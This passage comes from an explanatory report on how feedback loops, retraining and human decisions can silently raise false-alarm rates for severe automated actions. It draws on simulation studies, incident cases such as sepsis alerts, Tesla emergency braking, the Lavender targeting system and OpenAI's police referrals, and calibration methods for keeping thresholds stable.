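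Suppose a classifier flags 200 of 1,000 harmless cases, and the operator records all 200 as threats. Only 800 cases still count as harmless, and all of them score below the threshold. To get back to a false-positive rate of 20%, the operator lowers the threshold until 160 of the 800 reach it. The classifier now flags 360 of the original 1,000 harmless cases, so the real rate is 36%, but the operator measures 20%.

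The classifier's scores did not change at all in this example. If r is the target rate and the operator repeats the procedure n times, each time with a fresh batch of cases, the real rate becomes

1 − (1 − r)^(n + 1)

For a small r, each update adds roughly another r to the false-positive rate. If the campus set its police threshold this way, the first update would double the rate from 0.01% to 0.02%. After nine updates it would be about 0.1%, or one false police call a day, but every report to the university would still list it as 0.01%. In the hospital simulation, the threshold was also based on the original, correctly labelled training records, which would have slowed this effect.

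Keeping the same threshold made the rise larger, probably because training on false deaths raises survivors' scores and choosing a new threshold offsets part of that increase. Shire and Kim successfully reset their thresholds using prompts they already knew were harmless. The same method fails if the alarms are used to determine which inputs count as harmless.

### Old data and sceptical doctors

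The way engineers update a model also affects how fast the rate rises. Adam and colleagues compared several methods:

| Data used in each update | Rise in the false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Latest batch only, one small adjustment | Largest |
| Past year only, full retraining | Among the largest |
| All later records but not the original training set, one small adjustment | Steep at first, then close to full retraining on everything |
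| Everything, including the original training set | Smallest |

An earlier study of the same hospital recommended retraining on the past year alone, because such a model adapted fastest when the hospital changed its record system. That is good advice if the labels are correct, but when there is a feedback loop, this approach discards the only records that the model has not influenced.

Adam and colleagues also varied how often the simulated doctors followed the model instead of their own judgement, from half the time to always. The false-positive rate rose more slowly when the doctors followed the model less often. The doctors' own error rate made little difference.

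In a more realistic version, doctors trusted the model less as its false-positive rate on the original training patients rose. This helped with XGBoost but not with the random forest. The random forest's threshold rose quickly as Adam and colleagues reset it on the accumulated data, so fewer of the original patients reached it. The false-positive rate on those patients therefore fell, and the doctors trusted the model more. A university could make the same mistake by checking each new classifier only on clips from its first year.

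### Choosing a model that resists the loop

In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) looked for choices made before deployment that limit the damage. They again assumed the worst case, in which every false positive becomes a wrong label.

Engineers often pick the threshold with the highest F1 score. On the hospital data, this gave a false-positive rate of 19%. A threshold with a 9% rate had a slightly lower F1 at first, but after a few years of updates its model ranked patients better on average. Adam and colleagues therefore recommend simulating a series of updates, including the feedback loop, before choosing a threshold. If data is too limited for that, they suggest choosing the threshold with the lowest false-positive rate that still gives acceptable performance.

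A low rate of wrong labels may offer less protection when threats are very rare. Adam and colleagues measure contamination as a share of all the data. By that measure, the campus police threshold causes little contamination, with one wrong label for every 10,000 harmless events. But in a hundred days the log would gain ten false attacks and only one real one, so a classifier that learns what an attack looks like from those eleven clips would learn mostly from false alarms involving umbrellas.

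At a starting rate of 20%, logistic regression deteriorated much less than neural networks with several layers, which can memorise wrong labels. Without the loop, the largest network eventually did better than logistic regression, so choosing the simpler model sacrifices some performance. Standard methods that discourage memorising, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training, also reduced the deterioration considerably.

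Correcting labels worked better than raising the threshold. Adam and colleagues compared two models. One had a 20% false-positive rate, and they corrected half of its wrong labels at random. The other had a 10% rate and no corrections. Both started with about the same number of wrong labels, but the model with corrections deteriorated less. A higher threshold removes only borderline mistakes and leaves the high-confidence ones, whereas random corrections remove some of both.

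Software was poor at finding the wrong labels by itself, and on a set of credit records, none of the three methods tested did better than chance. On the hospital data, the best remedy was to leave every flagged case out of the next update. On the campus, that would remove most of the attacks from the training data. Over 1,000 days, the classifier would discard the 6 attacks it caught along with the 100 false alarms, leaving only the 4 attacks it missed to learn from.

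Hospitals often test a model in a silent trial, in which doctors do not see its predictions. Such a trial can measure the model's initial accuracy but cannot reveal a feedback loop, because the hidden predictions do not affect treatment.

### When the response prevents the harm

Retraining on past decisions can also make a classifier less sensitive. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when a new score replaces one that people already use to decide whom to help. Suppose a score warns that a patient is likely to need emergency care, and a doctor changes the patient's medicine in time to prevent it. The record shows that the patient stayed well. A model trained on such records learns that similar patients are safe, and if it replaces the old score, doctors may stop giving them the help that kept them well.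 Their emergencies then start appearing in the records again, so repeated naive updates can make the scores swing up and down.

On the campus, a locked door might turn away an armed intruder before anyone sees a weapon. If the log lists the event as harmless, the next version of the classifier will give similar intruders lower scores. False police calls could be raising scores at the same time. To predict whether scores will rise or fall overall, the university has to work out how each response affects what gets logged.

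Later work mainly describes these loops in more general terms. In *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024) treat each round of use and retraining as a function that turns one distribution of data into the next. They derive conditions under which a model's measured errors shrink towards zero or spread without limit, and test the results on two artificial datasets. Errors can shrink towards zero because the data have come to agree with the predictions, as in the campus log with its 96% success rate.

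*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on predictions that change what they predict, includes validation data in its definition of a model feedback loop. Past decisions can therefore contaminate both the data that engineers use to train a model and the data they use to check it. The review also warns that the effects may appear only after a model has been in use for some time.

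Neither work followed a real threat classifier through repeated retraining, so it is unclear how fast false alarms would rise in practice. There is some evidence of a loop outside simulations, but it concerns house prices. Adam and colleagues cite an analysis which found that automatic estimates on the property website Zillow amplified pricing errors, particularly when an estimate was too high.

### Drift in human labels

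The university could instead pay people to label the footage, but their standards can change too. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 48 students a series of 800 computer-generated faces and asked whether each person was a threat. For half the students, the share of faces from the threatening end of the range fell from 50% in the first 200 trials to 6% in the last 450. These students began to call faces threatening that they had earlier judged harmless. The other students, who saw threatening faces half the time throughout, did not change their standard.

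Levari and colleagues found the same effect when people judged whether dots were blue or purple. It persisted when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, and even when they paid them to stay consistent.

If people who label training data behaved like this, a quiet year on campus would produce more false threat labels. But Levari and colleagues studied people's judgements and did not train a classifier on them. Later experiments also suggest that the effect depends on feedback. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment with and without telling participants after each answer whether they were right. As blue dots became rare, participants called more dots blue without feedback and fewer dots blue with it.

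The widening is also less reliable with realistic images. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked medical professionals and novices to pick out abnormal blood cells. When abnormal cells became rarer, both groups became less willing to call a cell abnormal if they received feedback, and changed little if they did not. In other studies they review, people who knew that targets were rare also became less willing to report one, even without feedback. Campus guards know that armed attacks are rare, so they may be more likely to miss one than to mistake harmless events for attacks.

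The most direct evidence about classifiers also concerns misses. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), Epping, Caplin and colleagues studied people labelling medical images on a crowdsourcing platform. The labellers missed more cases when the condition was rare, and neural networks trained on their labels made largely the same pattern of errors. Human bias can therefore pass into a classifier, but here it made the classifier less likely to raise an alarm. Giving labellers feedback on a more balanced mix of examples reduced the problem. Asking them for probabilities and correcting the combined answers also helped, cutting the crowd's miss rate to about 9% with false alarms near 3%.

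Individual labellers can change for other reasons. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined records from 2,571 people who had each labelled 200 everyday images, and found 18 whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of the session. A few tired or careless labellers would add errors, but not necessarily by labelling too many cases as threats.

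A human label may not be independent of the classifier. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes a common practice called pre-annotation, in which an AI system suggests labels for thousands of documents and people review and correct them. If a campus guard sees an incorrect label such as "armed person, 0.97" before watching a clip and accepts it without checking carefully, the classifier's mistake enters the training data as a human judgement.

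### The cost of never retraining

Never updating the classifier would avoid the loop. Adam and colleagues tested this in their 2020 simulation by training a random forest on the earliest two years of hospital records and leaving it unchanged for the next two decades. This fixed model ranked patients much worse than a model they updated regularly with correct labels. When they added the feedback loop, the fixed model did better than the updated one.

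So retraining helped when the labels were right but did harm when the model had corrupted them. The campus also faces attackers who adapt, so leaving its classifier unchanged is a worse option there than in a hospital. The campus needs a supply of labels that the classifier's alarms have not altered.

### Labels that are safe to learn from

A label is safe in this respect if it would have been the same whether or not the system had responded. "Police attended" does not meet this condition, but "the person was carrying a gun when the camera recorded them" does if someone established it from evidence that the response could not have changed. On the campus, an investigator could watch the footage up to the police call, without seeing the score, and record whether there was a weapon. The label would then be the same even if the student ran away when armed officers arrived.

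Such evidence does not always exist. Nobody can observe whether a patient who died in palliative care would have survived with treatment. For these cases, Adam and colleagues suggested in a 2022 paper that doctors' opinions be recorded for a random sample of patients, both before the doctor sees the prediction and immediately afterwards. The difference shows how much the model influenced the doctor, and engineers can leave out cases where the prediction looks unreliable.

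Liley and colleagues discuss a stronger method, in which nobody uses the score for one group of people. That group's outcomes give labels that the score hasn't influenced, but its members lose any benefit the score would have brought. A university could not ignore a suspected gunman to improve its training data, though it could hide the score from whoever labels the footage.

Severe actions are rare enough for an investigator to review each one, since the campus makes only about ten false police calls in a hundred days. The engineers should then put the cleared events back among the harmless ones before they choose the next threshold, because leaving them out doubles the false-positive rate at the first update. With a hundred false log entries a day, the investigator would have to review a random sample instead. The investigator also needs a sample of events that raised no alarm, since an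 attack that the system missed may otherwise enter the training data as harmless.

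## Recorded escalations and what caused them

Researchers have produced runaway false alarms in simulations, but there are also records of working systems, such as recall notices, letters to ministers and operators' accounts. If continual learning has ever made a severe action easier to trigger in a working system, an outsider might find evidence of it in these records.

A case is useful here only if it includes a documented change. A single false alarm doesn't show one, because every classifier makes some mistakes at a steady rate. This is true even of a serious false alarm, such as the one that sent armed police to a student in Baltimore County, Maryland. The questions for each case are what the system perceived, what action followed, what had changed and who knew. The answers determine whether the bar for a severe response was silently lowered.

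### Sepsis alerts in the first wave of COVID-19

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many US hospitals use, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. According to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the score is the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. The university's hospitals alerted staff when a score reached 6. By the cost rule, that threshold makes sense if missing a case is about 16 times as bad as a needless alert.

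Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts that a threshold of 6 would produce, with at most one per patient per day. They lined up the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case:

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
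| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and daily alerts rose by 43%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported getting too many.

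Part of the rise in the share of patients with alerts came from hospitals cancelling elective surgery, which removed many fairly healthy patients who would never have triggered an alert. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered one, the original 953 alerts spread over the remaining 6,634 patients would raise the share to only 14%. Cancellations can't add alerts, so the other 410 alerts a day must have had another cause.

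Karandeep Singh, one of the study's authors, offers two explanations in the University of Michigan article. The patients who filled the hospitals were more seriously ill, so more of them may have warranted an alert. The model may also have become less accurate because the patient population had suddenly changed, a problem known as dataset shift. The first explanation is plausible, since Wong and colleagues cite research in which more than a quarter of hospitalized patients during the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died.

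The counts alone can't settle the matter, because the share of patients with alerts combines true and false ones:

share with alerts = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of patients were developing sepsis before the pandemic, and that the model flagged 60% of them and 6.7% of the other patients. It would then have flagged about 9% of all patients, as it originally did. That share would rise to about 21% if 26% of patients were now developing sepsis and the model worked as before, or if sepsis was no more common but the false-positive rate had risen to 18%. Telling these explanations apart requires checking which flagged patients had sepsis, but Wong and colleagues did not evaluate the model's accuracy.

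They also point out that hospitals had mostly designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections. An alert for a COVID-19 patient could therefore be right about how ill the patient was and still lead staff to the wrong procedure. Whether such an alert counts as a false alarm depends on what the hospital wanted the model to find.

An alert is a mild action, so in either case this did not silently lower the threshold for a severe one. An alert does take up a nurse's time, and too many can lead staff to ignore the important ones. If the hospitals had connected the score to an automatic treatment, the same 43% rise would have been far more serious, and keeping the threshold at 6 would not have prevented it.

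### False emergency braking in Tesla cars

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent new software to cars in an early-access programme for its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Beta). By the next morning, customers were reporting false collision warnings and sudden emergency braking.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), a filing that US law requires, traces unnecessary automatic braking to new software that could break the communication between two chips when a car woke from certain parked modes. One of the chips slept in those modes to save power. When the communication broke, the neural networks that processed video ran less regularly than they should have. The car then sometimes calculated a negative speed for another vehicle, which presumably made that vehicle seem to be approaching, and the car could brake to avoid it.

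Braking hard for no reason is a severe action because the car behind may hit the one braking. Tesla's recall covered 11,704 cars, and the company knew of no crashes or injuries.

Within hours of the first reports, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not installed it and switched off emergency braking or restored older software in the others. By Sunday evening, its engineers could reproduce the fault at will and had written a correction, which they began sending out on Monday morning. Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced the return to the older version on Sunday and said such problems were "to be expected with beta software". By 29 October, all but 17 of the cars had the corrected software or a later version.

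This meets the definition of a silent lowering, because harmless situations triggered emergency braking more often and nobody at Tesla had agreed to that. Tesla didn't say how many false braking events there were, so outsiders can't calculate how much the false-positive rate rose. But the events weren't due to chance, because engineers traced them to one fault and could reproduce it at will.

The cars may have applied the same standard for braking as before, but to false information about speed, rather than acting on weaker evidence. The engineer who has to repair the fault needs to know which happened, but the distinction does not help a driver whose car brakes on an open road. The definition covers both cases because it counts how many harmless situations end in the severe action, whichever part of the system is responsible.

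The failure came from a fault in the connection between the chips, and Tesla fixed it by repairing that connection. The networks had learned from examples at some earlier time, but that learning did not cause the failure. The update might well have passed the check that Shire and Kim recommend, which runs stored harmless inputs through the old and new versions, because the networks could have given normal results on a test computer. To find the fault, engineers would have had to run the check on a car's own chips just after one of them had woken up.

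### The rating needed for an air strike

The Israeli military and its critics disagree about the basic facts of Lavender, a system that assessed people in Gaza as possible militants. *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the news site Local Call, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that began in October 2023. By their account, the army trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then used surveillance data to rate almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. People with high ratings became potential targets, and the army often bombed them at home.

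The officers describe several changes. Before the war, the army attacked only senior commanders in their homes, and only after an officer had cross-checked the evidence against each one. After the Hamas attack of 7 October, it began attacking members of every rank at home. Until then, Lavender had been an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its targets by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind each name. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

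That resembles the university forwarding its guard alerts to the police, because a rating that had only supported human judgement now led to a much harsher action. But here, according to the officers, the army authorised the change.

A senior officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., said that on a day without targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". The magazine added in square brackets that this meant targets whose rating was high enough to authorise a strike, and the rest of the interview supports that reading. According to the magazine, B. explained that a lower rating threshold made Lavender mark more people, 37,000 of them at its peak. B. also said that the numbers kept changing because they depended on "where you set the bar" for being a Hamas operative. At times the definition was broader, and the system then marked police officers and civil defence workers.

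B. may therefore have been describing two different changes. The army can accept a lower rating, or it can widen its definition of an operative, which could change the ratings if it affects the training data. Another source, who worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. In the source's view, this made the system more likely to select civilians whose communications looked similar. The umbrella labels on the campus would have the same effect, but Lavender's labels were chosen by people rather than created by past alarms.

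The army also changed how many civilians it was prepared to kill in a strike on a junior militant. B. said the limit was 15 in the first week, then dropped to five, which made attacks difficult, and later rose again.

The Israeli military rejects this account. It told the magazine that it does not use artificial intelligence to identify people as militants, that such systems are only auxiliary tools, and that an analyst must independently verify every target. It also denied that there was a list of 37,000 people to be killed, and said it assesses the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike individually.

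Even if the officers' account is accurate, the 90% figure would not justify strikes at a lower threshold. A sample of several hundred is large enough to estimate precision to within a few percentage points, but the estimate applies only to the threshold in use when the staff drew the sample. If officers later accepted lower ratings on days when the army was short of targets, the additional targets would normally be less likely to be militants than those in the sample, and the error rate on those days could be well above 10%.

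If 10% of 37,000 people were misidentified, that would be 3,700 people. Because Gaza had 2.3 million residents, the false-positive rate would be only about 0.16%, which would look excellent in a published evaluation.

If B. is right, officers lowered the bar deliberately because people "really shouted" at them for more targets. This is different from a bar that drops without anyone noticing. A demand for a certain number of actions can lower the threshold even when the classifier works as intended. For example, if the university required a police call every day, the campus would have to call the police at the score at which it now locks the doors, and the false-positive rate for police calls would rise tenfold.

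It is less clear who had the authority to lower the bar. According to the magazine's sources, fairly low-ranking officers could decide whom to add to the programs that tracked people to their homes. One source added about 1,200 people "of my own accord" because the number of attacks had fallen. He said that in retrospect this seemed a serious decision, and that senior people did not make such decisions. If commanders had delegated these decisions, they were authorised, however bad. Otherwise, an officer who changed the rating threshold would be like the campus technician who edits a number without permission. The loose labels could have had a similar effect if the commanders who approved the strikes did not know about them. None of the sources describes Lavender becoming more permissive because it learned from its own strikes.

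### OpenAI's criteria for reporting users to the police

In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of a user in Canada for violent content. Human reviewers banned the account but did not report it to the police. More than seven months later, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. At the time, OpenAI required credible and imminent planning for a report to the police, and the reviewers had found none. "Several months" before the letter, on the advice of mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts, OpenAI loosened its criteria so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be reported. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the June 2025 account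 under the new criteria.

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), classifiers and other automated tools flag a conversation, and trained staff read it in context. Staff refer cases that might lead to serious harm for deeper investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. The classifier's threshold therefore applies only at the first step, and the change O'Leary describes was to the written criteria that people apply at the end.

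Reporting someone to the police is a severe action. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes a farmer in Brazil whom police arrested after OpenAI passed information to the FBI. Police accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says investigators received only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Depending on whether the accusation is true, OpenAI's report may have saved a child's life or led to the jailing of an innocent man.

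OpenAI lowered this bar on purpose, but the public learned about the change only after the shooting. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer when asked exactly when the new criteria took effect. OpenAI has published no estimate of how many more harmless users the criteria would affect, so an outsider can't tell whether the people who approved them had considered that number.

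After such an attack, almost all the pressure is for more reports. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, argued that companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds" and called for a national standard. His case is strong in one respect, because a company that decides for itself when to call the police answers to nobody for the reports it fails to make. But the public learns of a shooting and may never hear that the police questioned someone over a short story they were writing with ChatGPT. A standard that responds only to missed attacks would keep lowering the threshold for reports.

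According to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, Canadian minister Evan Solomon said that OpenAI's chief executive had agreed to review old cases under the new criteria. The company did not specifically confirm this. Such a review could produce a batch of reports in a single month even if users' behaviour had not changed.

O'Leary also promised that OpenAI would periodically assess the thresholds of its automated systems. These thresholds could shift without anyone deciding to change them. If a retrained classifier flagged twice as many harmless conversations, the number that reached the police would depend on how well staff screened out the extra ones.

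### Locked accounts and quarantined email

Companies often lock accounts and quarantine email automatically, and in 2025 several admitted doing so by mistake. Their explanations are much less detailed than Tesla's.

The closest match to a learning failure comes from Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations. Starting on 22 April 2025, a machine learning model in the service marked legitimate messages from Adobe as spam for two days. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* reports that the messages resembled spam and that those with links to Adobe were particularly affected. On 25 April, customers noticed that messages from Gmail accounts were going into quarantine. BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025) reports that Microsoft blamed a machine learning model for this too and had fixed the problem by early May.

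Nobody had decided to quarantine more harmless email, so these two cases meet every part of the definition except severity. They were not severe because an administrator can release a quarantined message, and most delayed messages do little harm. Retraining could well have been the cause, since a spam filter has to keep learning about new attacks. But an unchanged filter could make the same mistake if spammers began sending links to Adobe, because legitimate messages with such links would then look more like current spam. Paubox, an email security company, lists similar Exchange Online faults in March, May and September, and another in February 2026 that quarantined legitimate messages.

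Microsoft also had a problem with a more serious action. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* describes mass lockouts at organisations that use Entra ID, Microsoft's service for managing logins. The system had flagged people's passwords as leaked, although some of the locked accounts had unique passwords. Many administrators suspected a new feature that looks for leaked passwords. Microsoft said it had generated the alerts inadvertently, but customers received different explanations. If losing access to a work account counts as severe, this was probably a silent lowering. The evidence points to a mistake in operating the service, and nothing suggests that a classifier had learned to give higher scores.

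Social media companies have been even less forthcoming. For months in 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned their Facebook or Instagram accounts. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that Meta accused some of them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. They lost photographs and business income, and some feared that the police would get involved. A wrongful ban of this kind is severe, even though Meta often reversed bans when the BBC asked about them.

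The BBC's *'There is a problem'* reported that Meta acknowledged a "technical error" that had wrongly suspended some Facebook Groups, but denied a wider problem. Tech Issues Today, a small news site, reported that Meta had quietly changed its policy so that it could ban people for actions as simple as liking a post. If that is right, some of the bans may have resulted from a deliberate decision, and others from a fault or the ordinary error rate of a very large system. Nobody outside Meta can tell how many of the complaints came from each cause.

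Pinterest had a similar wave of complaints in the spring of 2025. Tech Issues Today quotes the company's May apology, which blamed an "internal error" for "over-enforcement" and the mistaken deactivation of some accounts. All Global News' *Pinterest Admits Mass Bans Were a Mistake* reports that the company said the error had nothing to do with its artificial intelligence. Pinterest evidently became stricter than it had intended, so this too was probably a silent lowering, but the cause is unknown and could be, for example, a mistyped threshold or a faulty list of banned links.

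### Comparing the causes

| Case | Action | Reported cause | Silent lowering of a severe action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alerts, 2020 | Alert to hospital staff | Sicker patients, a less accurate model, or both | No, the action is mild |
| Tesla, 2021 | Emergency braking | Communication fault after an update | Yes |
| Lavender, 2023 | Air strike | Officers accepted lower ratings, by their own account | Not if they had the authority |
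| OpenAI, 2025 | Report to the police | Company loosened its written criteria | No, the company decided on it |
| Exchange Online, 2025 | Email quarantine | Fault in a machine learning model | No, the action is mild |
| Entra ID | Account lockout | Alerts generated by mistake | Probably |
| Facebook Groups, 2025 | Suspension of a group | Unspecified "technical error" | Probably |
| Pinterest, 2025 | Account deactivation | Unspecified "internal error" | Probably |

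None of these eight cases shows continual learning causing a severe escalation. An operator blamed a learned model in only one, Exchange Online, and the action there was mild. Where the cause of a severe escalation is known in any detail, it was a software fault or a human decision.

An operator that guarded only against bad retraining would therefore have missed the best-documented failures. Tesla's fault came with an ordinary software update. In the Lavender account, people changed what counted as enough evidence, and testing the classifier would have revealed no fault. The campus needs to know whenever more harmless events lead to a police call, even if the engineers are certain they have not retrained anything.

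### Why a learning failure would be hard to see

The eight cases are a small, unrepresentative sample, so the absence of a learning failure among them is weak evidence that such failures are rare. Nearly every admitted error began abruptly. Drivers complained the morning after the Tesla update, and Exchange Online's customers noticed the missing Gmail messages on the day the problem began. A classifier that becomes slightly more permissive with each update produces no sudden change to prompt complaints.

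Suppose one update raises the campus's rate of false police calls by 45%, from one every ten days to about one every seven. An observer who knew the original rate and counted every false call would need almost a year of records for an 80% chance of detecting the change with an ordinary statistical test. The engineers might release several more updates in that time.

Most observers know far less than that. Rijo reports that OpenAI made over 200 reports to the police between July and September 2026 but gave no figure for an earlier quarter and did not say how many conversations it had examined. With N for that number of conversations, the sepsis formula gives:

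reports = N × [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

Here the two rates describe the whole process, including the human review. If the number of reports rose to 300 in a later quarter, ChatGPT might have more users, more of them might be planning violence, the reviewers might have become better at finding real threats, or more harmless people might be getting reported to the police. It's impossible to tell from the total alone which of these happened, and only the last would mean the bar had dropped for innocent users.

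OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to including the number of police reports per country or the number of accounts banned. Even with those figures, the false-positive rate would be unknown unless OpenAI also found out which reports were mistaken.

The people affected can't fill this gap. Someone who loses an account sees the decision but not the score, and doesn't know whether last month's classifier would have led to the same decision. They may not be able to prove that they were harmless. The company can compare the two versions, but it has little reason to publish the result, and a phrase like "technical error" could describe almost any cause. Tesla's explanation is much more precise because car makers must by law describe a safety defect and its cause to the regulator, while nobody has an equivalent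 duty to explain a wave of account bans.

The operator may not know either, because false alarms can't be identified from a log in which every police call is recorded as a real attack. To find a learning failure, the university would need to keep the old version of the classifier and run it and the new version on the same correctly labelled events.

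## What to hold fixed: the number, the false-alarm rate or the model

Suppose the university orders its engineers to keep the trigger for police calls fixed. They could leave the threshold at 3.72, keep the false-positive rate at 0.01%, or keep using the same classifier for police calls while the rest of the system moves on to newer versions. These policies have the same effect until something changes:

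| Held fixed | An update adds 0.5 to every score | A festival fills the campus with stage weapons | Attackers adopt a new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number 3.72 | False calls rise 6.4-fold | False calls rise sixfold | The updated classifier may catch it |
| The false-positive rate | Engineers raise the threshold to 4.22 and the rate stays at 0.01% | False calls rise sixfold until engineers reset the threshold on festival events | The updated classifier may catch it |
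| The classifier for police calls | Nothing changes | False calls rise sixfold | The old classifier may miss it |

Holding the number fixed is the easiest policy to audit, since anyone can read a setting. But it protects only against someone editing that setting, because the meaning of a score of 3.72 depends on the classifier that produced it.

### Freezing the classifier for severe actions

The university could keep last year's classifier for police calls and let newer versions handle the log, the guard alerts and the doors. Updates then couldn't change the number of police calls. If attackers found a method that the old classifier missed, the newer one could still lock the doors and alert a guard, who could phone the police a few minutes later than an automatic call would have reached them.

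A frozen classifier's false-positive rate can still rise. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a malware classifier that researchers trained on three months of files and then left unchanged, with a threshold meant to give a 0.1% false-positive rate. In two of the later months the actual rate was 0.35% and 0.62%, while AUROC never fell below 0.9986. Malware from unfamiliar families grew from 1.3% to 18% of the monthly total. The frozen classifier caught 70% to 96% of it, depending on the month, compared with 97% to 99% of malware from familiar families. When the researchers retrained the classifier every month, the false-positive rate stayed between 0.03% and 0.19% in all but one month, and detection in the last two months was 99.5%, compared with 96.2% for the frozen classifier.

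The false-alarm rate can also change within days. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) tests a system that recognises ships by their radio signals. A threshold chosen for 5% false alarms produced 20.9% when the researchers reused it at least ten days later, although the system still ranked the signals properly. Resetting the threshold on some of the newer signals brought the rate back to 5.3% without changing the model.

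Other frozen classifiers last longer. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) describes one that kept up its detection for nine months on files from the same source, but at the same threshold caught only 55% of the malware in a collection from elsewhere. A frozen classifier also needs its inputs to stay the same. When the researchers withheld the text strings inside each file from another frozen detector, its false-positive rate rose from 1.17% to 2.58%. New cameras could raise the campus classifier's false-positive rate in the same way.

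Another drawback of freezing the classifier is that the university must eventually replace it. All the postponed changes then arrive in one update, and the engineers need a way to carry the threshold over to the new version.

### A score with a constant meaning

*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a method for carrying over every threshold at once when a model is retrained. Berlin works at Cisco, which sells classifiers to customers who choose their own thresholds. In Cisco's example, if a customer has chosen to block about 1 request in 1,000, retraining should not silently change that to 1 in 200.

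The method adds a conversion step between the classifier and everything that uses its scores. After each retraining, the engineers do the following:

1. They run a large set of harmless inputs through the new classifier and sort the scores.
2. They estimate the false-positive rate at each score. If n is the number of inputs, a threshold at the k-th highest score has a rate of roughly k/n. Berlin uses (k − 0.3175)/(n + 0.365), a small correction for having picked the threshold from the same sample.
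3. They convert each original score into a released score that depends only on this rate.
4. They ship the conversion with the classifier, in a file of under 200 kilobytes.

For rates p between 10% and 0.01%, the conversion is

released score = −0.1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(p)

so the released score rises by 0.2 each time the rate falls tenfold. A released score of 0.5 always stands for a 0.1% false-positive rate and 0.7 for 0.01%, whichever version of the classifier is running. The campus could write its four triggers as 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and never edit them.

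Before the update, a score of 3.72 converted to 0.7, and the system called the police. The retrained classifier gives 0.064% of harmless events a score that high, so 3.72 now converts to 0.54, and the system locks the doors but doesn't call the police.

Berlin tested the method on a public set of 284,807 card payments, of which 492 were fraudulent. He fitted the conversion on 59,706 harmless payments and checked it on 139,315 others:

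| Released score | Intended rate | Rate on the other payments | Campus action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 10.053% | Log the event |
| 0.3 | 1% | 1.023% | Alert a guard |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.1005% | Lock the doors |
| 0.7 | 0.01% | 0.0093% | Call the police |

The relative error was at most 2.3% for the three milder levels and 7.2% for the most severe. The 7.2% is partly luck, because it comes from only 13 payments. The 95% confidence interval for that level's rate is 0.0050% to 0.0160%, so the true rate could be half the target or well above it.

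The test also covered just one classifier and one random division of the same data. It shows that the conversion works on new inputs of the same kind, but Berlin did not retrain the classifier and compare two releases, which is the situation the method is for. The campus should also check how finely a new classifier separates its top scores, because the conversion can't recover distinctions that the classifier doesn't make. Berlin chose a simple classifier because a more complex one gave scores too close to the maximum for him to set a rate much below 0.1%.

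A constant score doesn't fix the false-positive rate of a trigger that combines several classifiers. If the campus called the police whenever either of two classifiers reached 0.7, the false-positive rate could be as high as 0.02%. Cisco therefore says that compound rules need to be measured separately.

### Radar and the Neyman–Pearson rule

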